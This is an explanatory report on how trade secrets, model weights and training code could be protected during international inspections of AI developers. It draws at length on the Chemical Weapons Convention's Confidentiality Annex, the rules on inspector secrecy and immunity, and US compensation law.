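# Protecting trade secrets and model weights during international inspections

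## What secrets would an AI inspection expose?

International inspections let the parties to an agreement verify on site that the others are keeping it. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) inspects chemical plants, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspects civil nuclear sites. Researchers have proposed similar visits to the data centres and laboratories where companies build advanced AI. Inspections have always risked exposing information that a site's owner wants to keep secret, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has a Confidentiality Annex on protecting it. The risk is greater at an AI site because, apart from the buildings and chips, most of what is valuable there is information that someone could copy.

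### What an AI developer holds

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, consists of a very long list of numbers, called the model weights, and a fairly short program that does arithmetic with them. Training begins with random weights. The software feeds in a piece of text, the model computes a guess at the next word or word fragment, and the software measures the error, L. The software then shifts every weight a little in the direction that lowers the error, using the rule w ← w − η∇L(w), where w is the list of weights, ∇L(w) is how the error changes as each weight changes, and η sets the size of the step. Developers of the largest models repeat this over trillions of words, on thousands of chips, for weeks or months. Later stages use examples written by experts, and tasks on which people or software grade the model's attempts.

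Running the finished model is simpler. An operator loads the weights onto chips, and the model produces a reply to a user's text one fragment at a time. The weights stay fixed during this process, and users see only the replies.

The weights are therefore the product itself. A rival that copied them could run the model without paying to train it, if it had enough chips. It could also train the model further for its own purposes, or train it to stop refusing dangerous requests. It is hard to work out from the weights how they were produced, so a thief who had only the weights would have a single model that would become outdated.

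An inspection could also expose training code, the software and settings used to produce a model. With the code, comparable chips and suitable data, a rival could attempt a similar model without repeating much of the engineering needed to keep thousands of chips working together without failures. Code also tends to contain the developer's algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods for training or running models better or more cheaply. Examples might include a better schedule for the step size used in training, or a way of grading the model's attempts that it cannot easily cheat. Many of these secrets could be described in a paragraph, so an expert visitor could memorize one. A rival who learned one would use its chips more efficiently for its next model and later ones, and the developer might never discover the leak.

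How much of this is secret is open to dispute. Noahpinion's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* argues that most or all of the leading American and Chinese companies probably already understand the industry-level technical metrics, so publishing them would be unlikely to shift the balance between firms or countries. That is plausible for broad facts, such as how capability rises with computing power, but less so for one firm's particular recipe, which an inspector reading its code would see.

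Training data includes public text that anyone can collect, but also licensed archives, expert-written solutions and large sets of practice tasks with automatic grading. A rival who saw these would save the cost of making them and would learn which skills the developer was working on. User data, such as prompts, uploaded files and logs, mostly belongs to other people. It can contain a hospital's records or a competitor's source code, and the developer usually has a duty to its customers to protect it. A commercial rival would learn who the customers are and what they use the model for. A foreign intelligence service might find the contents more useful than anything the developer wrote.

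Research plans cover failed experiments, the size and date of the next training run, and the chips on order. A competitor who read them would avoid dead ends and could time its own releases.

Most of this can qualify as a trade secret, which is information that has commercial value because it is secret and that its owner takes reasonable steps to keep secret. The World Trade Organization's agreement on intellectual property uses essentially this test. Protection ends once the information becomes generally known, no matter who was at fault, and a court can award damages but cannot restore the secrecy. A firm that showed its methods to visitors who owed it no duty of confidence could later struggle to argue that it had taken reasonable steps.

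### Commercial loss and security loss

Discussions of AI secrecy often merge a firm's fear of losing its lead over competitors with a state's fear that a rival power or a criminal group will acquire a capability it could not have built. A leak can cause both kinds of harm, but often it causes only one.

A leaked secret can harm the developer's business, public security, or both. If an inspector passed an American developer's training method to another American developer, the first firm would suffer a serious loss, but its government might hardly care. The public could suffer much more if a criminal group obtained the weights of a model that is good at breaking into computer systems, though the direct commercial damage might be modest because the group would not compete for the developer's customers. Research plans are valuable to a competitor but almost useless to a criminal. Some firms deliberately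 publish their weights, which are then no longer a commercial secret but may still pose a security risk.

The stakes are even higher between states. Scher and Thiergart observe in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2024) that international cooperation might not be necessary if strong export controls on chips and very strong security around weights preserved the American lead. On that view, keeping the weights secret is part of national defence. A government that takes this view would see an inspection that leaked weights as a strategic defeat, even if the firm were fully compensated.

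Legal safeguards such as contracts, damages and a ban on working for competitors can partly address commercial fears, but they do little against a hostile state, because a court order will not stop it from using what it has learned.

### What an inspection is

The parties to an international agreement are normally states, which bind their companies through national law. The inspectors may work for an international body, as OPCW and IAEA inspectors do, or for the other state in a bilateral agreement. In this report, "the host" means both the inspected state and the firm whose site is inspected. Both want to protect the site, but not always the same parts of it. A firm may also want to hide its methods from its own government.

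Scher and Thiergart describe a fairly modest visit, in which inspectors count a data centre's chips and install security cameras, mainly to make sure that declared chips do not leave. They judge that states could begin such visits immediately if they granted access. They also argue that physical access can often substitute for unfinished technical tools. This lets inspections begin sooner but makes secrets harder to protect, because inspectors have to see more in person when the tools are less mature.

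Arms-control practice distinguishes routine inspections from challenge inspections. A routine inspection is planned and covers a site that a state has declared, so the host knows roughly what will happen, can agree the procedures in advance and can put sensitive material away. A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site, requested by another state that suspects a violation. Surprise makes challenge inspections useful, but it also endangers secrets because the firm may never have prepared for visitors. The requesting state may also have commercial or intelligence reasons for choosing that site.

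An AI agreement would probably need both routine and challenge inspections. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) splits verification into checking that declared uses of large-scale computing follow the rules and checking that no undeclared uses exist. Routine inspections suit the declared uses. Challenge inspections suit cases where there is suspicion of a hidden data centre, or of hidden work inside a known one.

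### Where things stood in early December 2026

No AI agreement provides for international inspections. What exists is a set of voluntary promises, some of them only weeks old.

On 29 September 2026, President Trump and executives of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (part of SpaceX) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the accord calls for four layers of control: internal controls on a model's capabilities and behaviour, an internal team that checks those controls, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and an independent committee of the board. It creates no new regulatory requirements. Trump called it "morally binding", and *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026)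 described it as formalised self-regulation. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, signed it but told reporters it was only a start.

The companies have since agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027. The pledges remain voluntary, and as Stan (2026) points out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, there is no deadline for the auditors to finish. These auditors will differ from inspectors in ways that directly affect secrecy. The company hires them and can write confidentiality into the contract. Under the agreement, they are to assess whether AI systems work as their designers intended, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026), whereas a foreign inspector would check whether a state had kept a promise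 to other states.

The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security followed on 9 November 2026. Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) lists leaders of nine countries, including France, Japan, Canada and the United Kingdom, and nine companies, including Anthropic, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. Neither the United States nor China signed. Developers promise to support testing by qualified independent evaluators "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk", and in keeping with "existing practices and arrangements". That wording leaves developers ample room to decide that a particular test is inappropriate. The signatories also agree to publish the "non-sensitive findings" of their evaluations, but there is no rule on who decides what is sensitive. They list verification among the areas that urgently need results, but they set up no inspectorate. Stanciuc (2026),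 in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reported a complaint from the French group CeSIA that the declaration lacks teeth.

On 23 November, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called on countries to develop, within a year, a global framework for managing AI risks, backed by independent oversight, Al Jazeera reported. His call does not oblige any state to admit inspectors.

The harder question is probably whether Washington and Beijing would accept each other's inspectors. At their summit in Beijing in May 2026, the two countries' presidents agreed a plan for government talks on AI safety, which Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* described as vulnerable to concerns over intent, access, verification and security. On 28 July 2026, leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for deliberately pacing AI development,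 according to Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China*. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) have drafted a treaty under which Washington and Beijing would lead a group of states in limiting the size of training runs, with verification as a central part. However, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026) write in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, dated 24 November, that the mechanisms they discuss vary in maturity and still need research and testing.

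### Enough to show compliance, and no more

A simple rule is enough to show where the trouble lies. Suppose an agreement capped every training run at 5 × 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. A developer declares one run, on 10,000 chips for 90 days. If each chip can perform 10¹⁵ operations a second and the software keeps it usefully busy 40% of the time, the total is

10,000 × 10¹⁵ × 0.4 × 7.8 million seconds ≈ 3.1 × 10²⁵ operations,

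which is within the cap. The other parties need only one fact from all this, that the total is below the limit. They have no reason to take the developer's word for it, however, and each figure they ask to check has a price. The 40% is a measure of how well the firm runs its chips, and competitors would like to know it. To confirm that the run was the one declared, inspectors might want to see code, data or weights.

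The same chips were in place for the other 275 days of the year. At the same rate, they could have performed another 9.5 × 10²⁵ operations, nearly twice the cap. The host therefore has to account for that time too, even though the chips may have spent all of it answering customers and running unannounced experiments. Checking one permitted training run thus extends to user data and research plans unrelated to the rule.

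Baker and colleagues find that much of the verification problem is the same whatever the rule. The parties must identify which models, data and code a developer used so that they can run the desired tests on them. The researchers say that confidentiality must protect these same things from theft, and they warn that verification without adequate restraint could itself compromise sensitive information. An inspection must reveal enough to convince a suspicious state that the host is complying, and nothing more.

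## What does the Chemical Weapons Convention say about confidential information?

The Chemical Weapons Convention has had to balance inspection against the protection of trade secrets at working factories since 1997. The treaty bans chemical weapons, but many of the chemicals used to make them are also used in dyes, plastics and medicines, so OPCW inspectors visit private plants whose owners need to protect information about their processes and customers. Two documents govern the information that inspectors collect there. The OPCW's *Annex on the Protection of Confidential Information*, or Confidentiality Annex, is part of the treaty. The much longer Policy on Confidentiality, whose current text is OPCW (2017), sets out procedures for applying the Annex's principles.

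To see how the rules work, suppose that a plant made 40 tonnes of thiodiglycol last year. Manufacturers use this chemical in inks and dyes, but it can also be used to make mustard gas. A competitor who knew the figure could estimate the plant's market share and perhaps its spare capacity.

### Declaring and checking the figure

The plant's government gives the figure to the OPCW before any inspector arrives. Thiodiglycol belongs to Schedule 2, one of the Convention's lists of dangerous chemicals. The treaty's *Annex on Implementation and Verification*, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, requires a state to declare every site that makes, processes or consumes more than one tonne a year of a chemical in thiodiglycol's part of that list. The yearly declaration gives the site's total production for the previous calendar year. Another declaration gives the site's expected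 production for the coming year and its timing, which a competitor might value even more. A site that exceeds ten tonnes a year is also subject to routine inspection.

Under paragraph 1 of the Confidentiality Annex, the OPCW may require only the minimum information it needs to do its work in good time, and must specify that information as precisely as possible. The minimum can still be extensive, because inspectors have to check that production matched the declaration, and the firm's own total can't confirm that. They might compare the total with batch logs, raw material deliveries and sales records, each of which reveals more about the business than the total does.

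The inspectors and the host may disagree about what is necessary. The Federation of American Scientists' copy of the *Annex on Implementation and Verification* includes the general rules for such disputes. Inspectors may examine any records they consider relevant. The host may object to a question put to plant staff, but if the head of the team insists that it is relevant, the host receives it in writing. A plant manager can still resist the question, but the team may note a refusal in its report, and other governments may later ask about it.

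### Who makes it confidential

Paragraph 2 of the Confidentiality Annex sets out two ways for information to become confidential. The state that supplied the 40-tonne figure can designate it confidential without showing that disclosure would do harm. The Director-General, who heads the OPCW's staff (the Technical Secretariat), can treat information as confidential if its disclosure "could reasonably be expected to cause damage" to the state concerned or to the working of the treaty. Under the OPCW Policy, the Director-General weighs the possible damage to a state, a firm or a person, and any selective advantage to somebody else, against the needs of verification and the benefits of publishing general information.

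Confidential information then receives one of three classifications, according to how much harm a leak would do.

| Classification | Harm from unauthorised disclosure | Typical contents |
|---|---|---|
| OPCW Restricted | Prejudicial to the treaty, a state, a firm or a person | General reports on verification, routine confidential letters |
| OPCW Protected | Substantial damage | Unpublished information about production processes, cost factors, inspection reports, facility agreements |
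| OPCW Highly Protected | Serious damage, including to national security or commercial secrecy | Samples and their analysis, process flow diagrams, site photographs, customer lists with quantities sold |

A state may classify its declarations at any of these levels. The United States marks all facility information in its declarations as Protected, under *Confidential Business Information*, a set of regulations from the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security. If a state sends unmarked information that looks confidential, the Director-General applies a provisional level and consults the state. The default is stricter during an inspection, when inspectors must treat unmarked sensitive information as Highly Protected unless the host tells them otherwise.

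### What leaves the plant

Paragraph 2 of the Confidentiality Annex allows some of the most sensitive papers to stay locked up at the inspected site. These are photographs, plans and other documents that inspectors need only for that facility. Inspectors read them during the visit and give them at least as much protection as Highly Protected material. The Secretariat does not classify these papers, because it never receives them. At sites that handle chemical weapons or the most dangerous chemicals, FAS's text also allows the OPCW to leave a sealed container of plans and photographs for its next visit.

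The state and the OPCW can negotiate much of this in advance through a facility agreement, a standing document that sets out how one site will be inspected. Paragraph 16 of the Annex requires any such agreement to cover the areas inspectors may enter, their access to records, sampling, the use of instruments and the storage of confidential information on site. For the thiodiglycol plant, the agreement could provide that inspectors read the batch logs in one office and leave them there. The state and the OPCW have 90 days after the first inspection to conclude the agreement, unless both consider it unnecessary.

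The Annex also requires inspectors to remove as little confidential information as they can. At the end of the visit, they meet the host's representatives and hand over their preliminary findings, with a list of all samples, documents and data they intend to take away. The head of the team signs, and the host countersigns to show that it has seen the list. The host can have copies of the information gathered about its plant. Under the OPCW Policy, anything missing from the list counts as irrelevant to the inspection, and inspectors must return it or destroy it under the host's supervision. The host therefore has a record of the material inspectors take away, but not of what they remember.

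The inspectors have ten days to write their final report. Under paragraph 17, the report may contain only facts relevant to compliance, and the Secretariat is to put those facts into less sensitive forms, if necessary, before sending the report to anyone other than the inspected state. In the example, the report could state that the plant's records agreed with its declaration without reproducing any batch logs.

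### Storage, sharing and release

At OPCW headquarters in The Hague, access to confidential information depends on what a person's job requires, not on rank. Each post has a written description of the access it needs. A state receives at least 30 days' notice before a staff member gains access to confidential information about activities on its territory. The Secretariat records who has consulted a confidential item and when. Access to Highly Protected information requires written authorisation case by case, and an employee who wants to copy it generally needs the consent of a second, senior staff member. Where verification allows, the Secretariat stores facility information under a code, so that a misplaced page does not immediately identify the plant.

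These procedures resemble those of a careful government office and should make casual leaks less likely and easier to trace. They would do less to stop a spy whose job required access to the figure.

Governments and the OPCW in The Hague may have to send each other confidential declarations. Diplomatic couriers traditionally carried these papers, but since 2014 states have also been able to use an encrypted electronic system. The OPCW's *Update on the Secure Information Exchange System* (2025) reports that 67 states had registered by 30 April 2025. By then, 40 of the 77 declarations received on activities in 2024 had come through the system. Its use is optional, and a state may name up to four people to send and receive documents.

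Paragraph 2 of the Confidentiality Annex requires the Secretariat to supply declarations routinely to other member states, because each state needs assurance that the rest are complying. A high classification affects how the Secretariat protects a declaration in transit, but the Secretariat still has to send it. This is a large exception to secrecy, since the plant's competitors may be based in some of the states that receive its declaration.

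Other states do not necessarily receive the 40-tonne figure, however. The Annex ties this duty to the rules in the Verification Annex, which list what the Secretariat gives other states about a Schedule 2 site on request. In the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's text, that list includes the site's name, owner and address, the plant's main activities and the name of the chemical, but not the tonnage or the production capacity. The OPCW update likewise refers to "redacted declarations", which the Secretariat distributes twice a year. National totals, which states also declare, are harder to disguise, because if a country has only one producer, its national production figure is the same as that plant's.

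A government that receives confidential information must protect it according to its classification and explain on request how it does so. Under the OPCW Policy, the explanation need only confirm that the government's standards are adequate, so the OPCW relies largely on the government's own assurance.

Releasing information beyond the OPCW and its member governments is much harder. The Director-General may publish general information about how the treaty is working, but needs a state's consent to publish anything that refers to that state. Confidential information can sometimes go to an outside body, such as the UN Security Council, without becoming public. If the state has not agreed, the OPCW's Executive Council or the Conference, in which all member states sit, decides whether to share it. The Secretariat cannot lower or remove a classification without the state's written consent. A classification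 lasts indefinitely unless the state sets an end date, so the plant's output could remain secret long after anyone had a commercial use for the information.

### Clothes, samples and accidental discoveries

The Policy defines information broadly, as anything that can provide knowledge, whatever its physical form. That includes documents, photographs, computer files, samples of chemicals, and the dust or soil that carries them. Even an inspector's clothes and personal belongings can be a source of information.

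A sample that inspectors take at a chemical plant to check for a banned substance may also contain traces of a catalyst that the firm keeps secret. Laboratory analysis of residue on an inspector's sleeve might also reveal the catalyst. The Policy therefore lets hosts and inspectors agree to clean equipment further, change clothes, or leave personal articles outside a sensitive area. If nothing else works, the equipment may have to stay at the site.

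The Policy distinguishes three cases when setting out what inspectors may do with information, based on its connection with the treaty. The plant's 40 tonnes are relevant to compliance, so inspectors may record and report the figure. The log sheet the host shows them may also include a secret reaction temperature that is irrelevant to compliance. Inspectors must not write the temperature down or pass it on, even to colleagues on the team. If it reaches The Hague by accident, the Secretariat must treat it as Highly Protected unless the state specifies otherwise. The host may be entitled to withhold other information altogether, such as the formula for an unrelated product in the next building, and inspectors must respect a refusal that is consistent with the host's obligations.

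Nobody can sort every item of information into relevant and irrelevant in advance. A plant's reaction temperature, for example, is irrelevant if the plant makes only what it has declared, but it might matter if inspectors suspect that the plant uses the same vessel to make something else. The Policy says that the judgement depends on the circumstances and leaves much of it to the people on site.

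### Limits on secrecy

A state could abuse this system by declaring everything confidential, so the Policy limits what a classification does. It obliges the OPCW to protect the information, but the state must still show that it has complied with the Convention and may not use the classification to conceal a violation. A host that denies access has to demonstrate compliance in some other way, for instance by covering part of a machine while letting inspectors see the rest.

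The host also cannot use secrecy as grounds to remove a fact from the inspectors' preliminary findings if they still consider it relevant after full consultation. The protective measures must not delay or obstruct the inspection. A state determined to cheat could still prolong the consultations or insist that an incriminating document was irrelevant. The inspectors could report this conduct, but it would be evidence of poor cooperation, which is weaker than evidence of a violation.

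### The firm's dependence on its government

Nearly all the rights described so far belong to the state. The Policy counts damage to a commercial firm as a reason for secrecy, but the firm has to persuade its government to classify a document or approve its release.

Under the US BIS regulations, confidential business information includes any result that identifies the quantity of a chemical produced, such as the 40 tonnes. During an inspection, the firm must point out such information to the Host Team, the government officials who accompany the inspectors. The Host Team decides whether it is irrelevant to the inspection and may be withheld. If inspectors do see it, the government's policy is to mark it Protected or Highly Protected, depending on its sensitivity. A firm that did not point it out could lose some of this protection.

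The treaty does little to protect a firm's confidential information from its own government, which also learns what the inspectors learn and may use it for other purposes. The government must give the information to a congressional committee with jurisdiction if the chairman or the senior opposition member asks in writing, and to other federal agencies that need it to enforce any law. The public cannot normally obtain the information through a freedom-of-information request, but officials may release it if they decide that doing so is in the national interest.

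### How the rules came about

The drafts already showed this dependence on governments. Greco (1991), in *The Protection of Confidential Information under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention*, noted that the draft annex did not mention proposals from the companies facing inspection. Greco doubted that it should, and suggested that states take the companies' advice into account where necessary. The final Annex does not mention companies.

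Firms nevertheless had considerable influence. The main Western chemical associations supported the treaty in principle but pressed for protection of their secrets, and they met the negotiators regularly in Geneva. They strongly favoured facility agreements, which could be tailored to each plant. Sweden proposed moving away from these agreements, partly because they were expensive. It also pointed out that without them the Secretariat would not have to store detailed information about each facility. This objection is fair, because a facility agreement has to describe the plant whose secrets it protects.

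France proposed a separate confidentiality annex in 1989 to bring the scattered provisions together. An early draft of the classification system sorted information by where it could go: to the public, to member states, to the Secretariat only, or nowhere beyond the inspected plant. The final system sorts it by the harm a leak would cause, with a separate decision about who needs to see it, so a Highly Protected declaration can go to other governments. The draft's fourth category remains in the rule about keeping papers locked up at the plant.

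Greco would have considered putting the classification system into the treaty itself, as an additional guarantee to states. The negotiators left it to the Policy instead. Member states adopted the Policy on 16 May 1997, according to OPCW (2005), and have since amended it by decisions of the Conference. This made the rules easier to update, but a firm's protection now depends partly on a text that governments can change without amending the treaty.

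Greco also warned that overly strict confidentiality rules could hide the information that gives people confidence in an arms control treaty. The IAEA had a good record of protecting confidential information, with few and minor allegations of staff misconduct, but it faced growing calls to tell the public more.

Most of the Policy was ready two years before the Convention took effect. In June 1995, an expert group under Antony Taubman of Australia completed a combined draft, which was published in the Preparatory Commission for the OPCW's *Expert Group on Confidentiality Eighth Report* (1995). The group had not settled how to compensate a firm for losses from a leak or how national courts should deal with the person responsible, and it asked governments to keep studying both questions.

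## What are inspectors forbidden to disclose, and what happens if they do?

The Chemical Weapons Convention places a personal duty of confidentiality on each inspector, because locked cabinets and countersigned lists cannot control what an inspector remembers. The duty is strict, but the OPCW has limited power to punish inspectors who break it, and a firm that loses a secret depends mostly on its own country's law for compensation.

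### The duty of silence

Paragraphs 5 to 12 of the Confidentiality Annex cover the OPCW's staff. Paragraph 7 forbids employees to disclose confidential information from their work to any unauthorised person, even after they leave the job. It also forbids them to give anyone outside the Secretariat any information they have access to through their work on a member state, confidential or not. An inspector who told a conference that a certain plant had looked half idle would break this rule, even if nobody had classified the observation.

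Paragraph 8 is the treaty basis for the rule against writing down a plant's secret reaction temperature. Managers must remind staff of the penalties for improper disclosure and consider each employee's record on confidentiality when evaluating performance.

Paragraph 9 requires each employee to sign an individual secrecy agreement with the Secretariat, which lasts for their employment and five years afterwards. The permanent duty in paragraph 7 is separate and comes from the treaty, which mainly binds states and the OPCW. The agreement is the employee's own signed promise, so it is probably easier to use in court. Under the OPCW Policy, the Director-General is to review the agreement for possible use in legal action after a serious breach.

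A former inspector who sold a secret six years after leaving would still violate the Annex. The OPCW could issue a written censure, refuse to employ the person again, or withhold financial entitlements such as Provident Fund payments. But the secrecy agreement would have expired, so it would be of little use against the sale, even if the information was still classified.

### Choosing and refusing inspectors

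A state can also keep out an inspector it distrusts. Paragraph 11 of the Annex requires that a state receive 30 days' notice before an employee gains access to its confidential information. For inspectors, the notice proposing their designation meets this requirement.

Part II of the Verification Annex, as published on the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site, lets states refuse proposed inspectors. The Secretariat sends each state the inspectors' names, nationalities, ranks, qualifications and experience. The state has 30 days to refuse anyone on the list in writing, and does not have to give a reason. If it does not reply, the OPCW treats the inspectors as accepted. A refused inspector may not take part in inspections on that state's territory, but other states may still accept them.

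A state may also object to an inspector it has already accepted, and the objection takes effect after 30 days. But once the state has received notice of an inspection, it may not try to remove anyone named on the team. This prevents a host from delaying a visit by objecting to the team's most capable member. A firm worried about an inspector must therefore persuade its government to object before the notice arrives.

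A state can refuse an inspector without proof, so it can act on a suspicion that would never support a prosecution. It could also abuse this right by rejecting everyone with the relevant expertise. If refusals leave too few inspectors or otherwise hamper the Secretariat's work, the Director-General must refer the problem to the Executive Council.

A challenge inspection may also include an observer from the state that requested it. The observer can enter only if the host agrees. The Policy makes the requesting state responsible for the observer's conduct and requires it to have effective legal penalties for a breach. These rules would offer little protection if that state had sent the observer to steal secrets.

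### Investigating a suspected breach

The Policy defines a breach as any unauthorised disclosure of OPCW information, regardless of intention or consequences. An employee can also violate the rules without disclosing anything, if careless handling creates a clear risk of disclosure. For example, leaving a confidential file on a train would probably be a violation, even if someone returned it unread.

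Under paragraph 19 of the Annex, the Director-General must promptly investigate if there is enough indication of a violation, or if a member state alleges a breach. A firm's complaint does not automatically trigger an investigation. The firm could send evidence to The Hague, but it would do better to persuade its government to make the allegation. The government should make it in writing and, if possible, describe the information, the time and place of the suspected leak, and the likely damage.

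The Director-General first decides whether there is a prima facie case, meaning evidence that, if true, could lead a reasonable person to find a violation. If there isn't, the investigation can end there. If there is, investigators may examine the OPCW's records, interview staff in confidence, and consult the governments concerned and any industry representatives they nominate. During the investigation, the Director-General may suspend the suspect, stop their pay or withdraw their access to files.

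The investigation ends with a report on whether a breach occurred, how serious it was and whether anyone profited. Those directly involved in the investigation, including any implicated employee and the state that complained, may see the full report. Other states may request a version without the confidential details. The Policy does not mention the firm as a recipient, so the firm may have to rely on its government to learn the findings.

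The Director-General must discipline any employee found responsible for a breach of confidentiality, though the employee may be able to appeal. In 1991, before the treaty was finished, Carnahan doubted in *Chemical Arms Control, Trade Secrets, and the Constitution* that employment penalties would deter a well-paid spy. An inspector offered several years' salary for a process might accept losing the job. The OPCW cannot imprison or fine anyone under criminal law, so a stronger punishment requires a national court.

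### Immunity from prosecution

An inspector's immunity can prevent such a prosecution. During a visit, inspectors have much the same protection as diplomats. The host may not arrest or detain them, search their papers, or prosecute them in its courts. After they leave, they keep their immunity only for acts that were part of their official functions. Carnahan thought that a similar provision in the draft treaty might make it possible to hold a spy personally liable after the visit. A prosecutor could argue that selling a secret is not an official act, but the inspector might reply that learning the secret was part of their official functions.

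The Director-General can waive an inspector's immunity, but must do so expressly. The Verification Annex allows this when immunity would impede the course of justice and waiving it would not harm the treaty's implementation. Under the Policy, the breach must also be serious, the investigation must have established individual responsibility, and someone must have suffered damage.

These conditions protect honest inspectors. Carnahan warned that inspectors might become timid if they expected that a state would fabricate an espionage charge after a vigorous inspection and that the Director-General would let that state try them. Even after a waiver, a suspect can be tried only if a government has them in custody and is willing to prosecute, and the theft might not be discovered until long after the inspector has gone home.

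Carnahan considered requiring each state to prosecute or extradite such suspects, as some other treaties do. But this could give an inspector's government too much influence over someone who is supposed to work independently. If that government had benefited from the theft, it might also treat the spy as a hero and impose a nominal sentence. The final Annex requires only that states cooperate "to the extent possible".

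### The Confidentiality Commission

If a breach involves both a member state and the OPCW, the Confidentiality Commission considers the dispute under paragraph 23 of the Annex. A state may request this if it is not satisfied with the Director-General's report and consultations have failed. Two states may also choose to bring a dispute between them to the Commission.

States nominate candidates for the Commission, and the Conference appoints 20 of them, four from each of the OPCW's five regions. Members serve in a personal capacity and may not hold any other OPCW office. Relevant backgrounds include dispute resolution, data security, international law and the chemical industry.

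The Commission first tries to mediate a settlement. If mediation fails, it writes a report with non-binding recommendations. It can issue a binding decision only in a dispute between two states that have both agreed to arbitration. Firms cannot bring a case, and the Commission cannot order the OPCW to compensate them. The Policy leaves compensation to national law or separate agreements, so the question the expert group left open in 1995 still has no common answer.

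### If an inspector sells a firm's process

Suppose the thiodiglycol plant is in the United States and uses a secret catalyst. Ten months after an inspection, a foreign competitor starts using the same catalyst. The American firm believes an inspector sold the secret and estimates its loss at $50 million.

Section 103 of the Chemical Weapons Convention Implementation Act of 1998, now in Title 22 of the U.S. Code, gives the firm several possible claims. Some involve a tort, a civil wrong for which a court can award damages.

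| Whom the firm might sue | Court | Claim | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| The OPCW | None | None | Paragraph 22 of the Annex rules out liability |
| The inspector | Federal district court | Damages for a tort | Immunity, and finding the inspector |
| The foreign competitor | Federal district court | Damages for acquiring or using the secret | Proving the link to the inspector, and collecting the money |
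| The US government | Court of Federal Claims | Compensation for a taking of property | A year's notice, and initial evidence of a leak |
| The US government | Federal district court | Damages for the inspector's tort | Proving the tort |

The firm cannot recover anything from the OPCW, because paragraph 22 of the Annex exempts it from liability for breaches of confidentiality by its staff. Before the treaty was complete, Carnahan thought that an American court might hear such a suit, although its success was doubtful. Pre-trial disclosure could also have exposed the OPCW's internal decisions and caused diplomatic embarrassment. Carnahan proposed giving the OPCW full immunity from damages suits in exchange for a fast international procedure for compensating firms. The Annex contains no such procedure.

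Immunity could block a claim against the inspector, because the American law waives only the US government's immunity. The firm could instead sue the competitor, which may have more money. The law allows American firms to sue foreign companies that acquire or use property as a result of an inspector's tort. The firm would still have to show that the catalyst came from the inspector and not from the competitor's own research, a hacker or a former employee. It might then need a foreign court's help to collect any damages. If the competitor were American, this provision would not apply, and the firm would have to rely on ordinary trade-secret law.

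The firm's own government is probably the best defendant, even though it did not steal the secret. The Fifth Amendment to the US Constitution requires the government to pay just compensation when it takes private property for public use, and the Supreme Court held in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) that this requirement can cover trade secrets. Carnahan expected the government to argue that the OPCW or its inspector was responsible for any taking. The 1998 Act largely removes this defence by allowing claims for takings that result from an inspector's actions and treating action under the Convention as the government's own.

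The firm must notify the US National Authority (the State Department) at least a year before filing a takings claim in the Court of Federal Claims. During that year, the government must seek redress through diplomacy and other means. The firm must then present initial evidence that an inspector or OPCW official divulged or took its information without authorisation. The judge considers the information's value and availability, and whether the technology appeared elsewhere within a reasonable time after the inspection. The competitor's use of the catalyst ten months later would help the firm's case, but it would not prove that the inspector was responsible.

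If the firm's initial evidence is sufficient, the government must disprove the claim. This helps the firm because a secret sale may leave few traces. The firm could still lose if the catalyst was widely known or the competitor plausibly developed it independently.

The catalyst would probably meet the Act's definition of confidential business information, which covers trade secrets and privileged, confidential commercial or financial information. The definition expressly includes chemical structures, plant design processes, technology, operating methods, sales, shipments, and details of the type or quantity of chemicals used or produced. The information must be obtained from an American person or firm, through the US government, or through an inspection on American territory.

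### Recovering the money and imposing sanctions

After paying the firm, the US government would try to recover the money from those responsible. If the inspector had acted at the direction of their country and that country refused to reimburse the United States, the Attorney General could sue it in the federal district court in Washington, D.C. The Attorney General could also seek the money through an international tribunal or the courts of the inspector's country.

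The Act also requires sanctions of at least ten years against an inspector whose conduct made the United States liable, and against foreign people or companies that knowingly helped disclose the information. The sanctions include blocking their property, banning loans from American banks and restricting exports to them. These measures could hurt a competitor with American suppliers or customers, but might have little effect on an inspector with no assets in the United States.

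A foreign government that knowingly encouraged the leak could lose arms sales, most aid and some exports for at least five years. The President may waive these sanctions for national security reasons, and full payment to the US government can suspend sanctions on people, companies or countries. The Act separately bars certain offenders, along with their spouses and minor children, from entering the United States.

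Most of these penalties apply only after a court holds the United States liable, so the firm may have to win its case before the government can punish anyone. A firm outside the United States would have to rely on its own country's law for compensation, since the OPCW Policy does not require states to pay it.

### The nuclear inspectors' rules

Article VII of the IAEA Statute, the agency's founding treaty, prohibits staff from disclosing "any industrial secret or other confidential information" they learn through their duties. The agency's staff regulations also prohibit employees from using non-public information for private advantage, even after they leave. Iran quoted these regulations in a complaint circulated as the IAEA's *Communication dated 4 February 2021 from the Permanent Mission* (2021).

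The agreements that individual states sign contain more detailed rules. Article 5 of the IAEA's *Standard Text of an Agreement* requires the agency to take every precaution to protect commercial and industrial secrets. The agency may give specific information about inspections to its Board of Governors and to staff who need it, but generally not to other states, whereas the OPCW must routinely supply declarations to its members. The IAEA may publish summaries about nuclear material only if the Board decides to and the states directly concerned agree.

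States also have more control over which inspectors the IAEA sends. The IAEA must obtain a state's consent to each inspector, whereas the OPCW can treat silence as acceptance. A state may object to an IAEA inspector at any time, but the agency's Board may step in if repeated refusals obstruct inspections.

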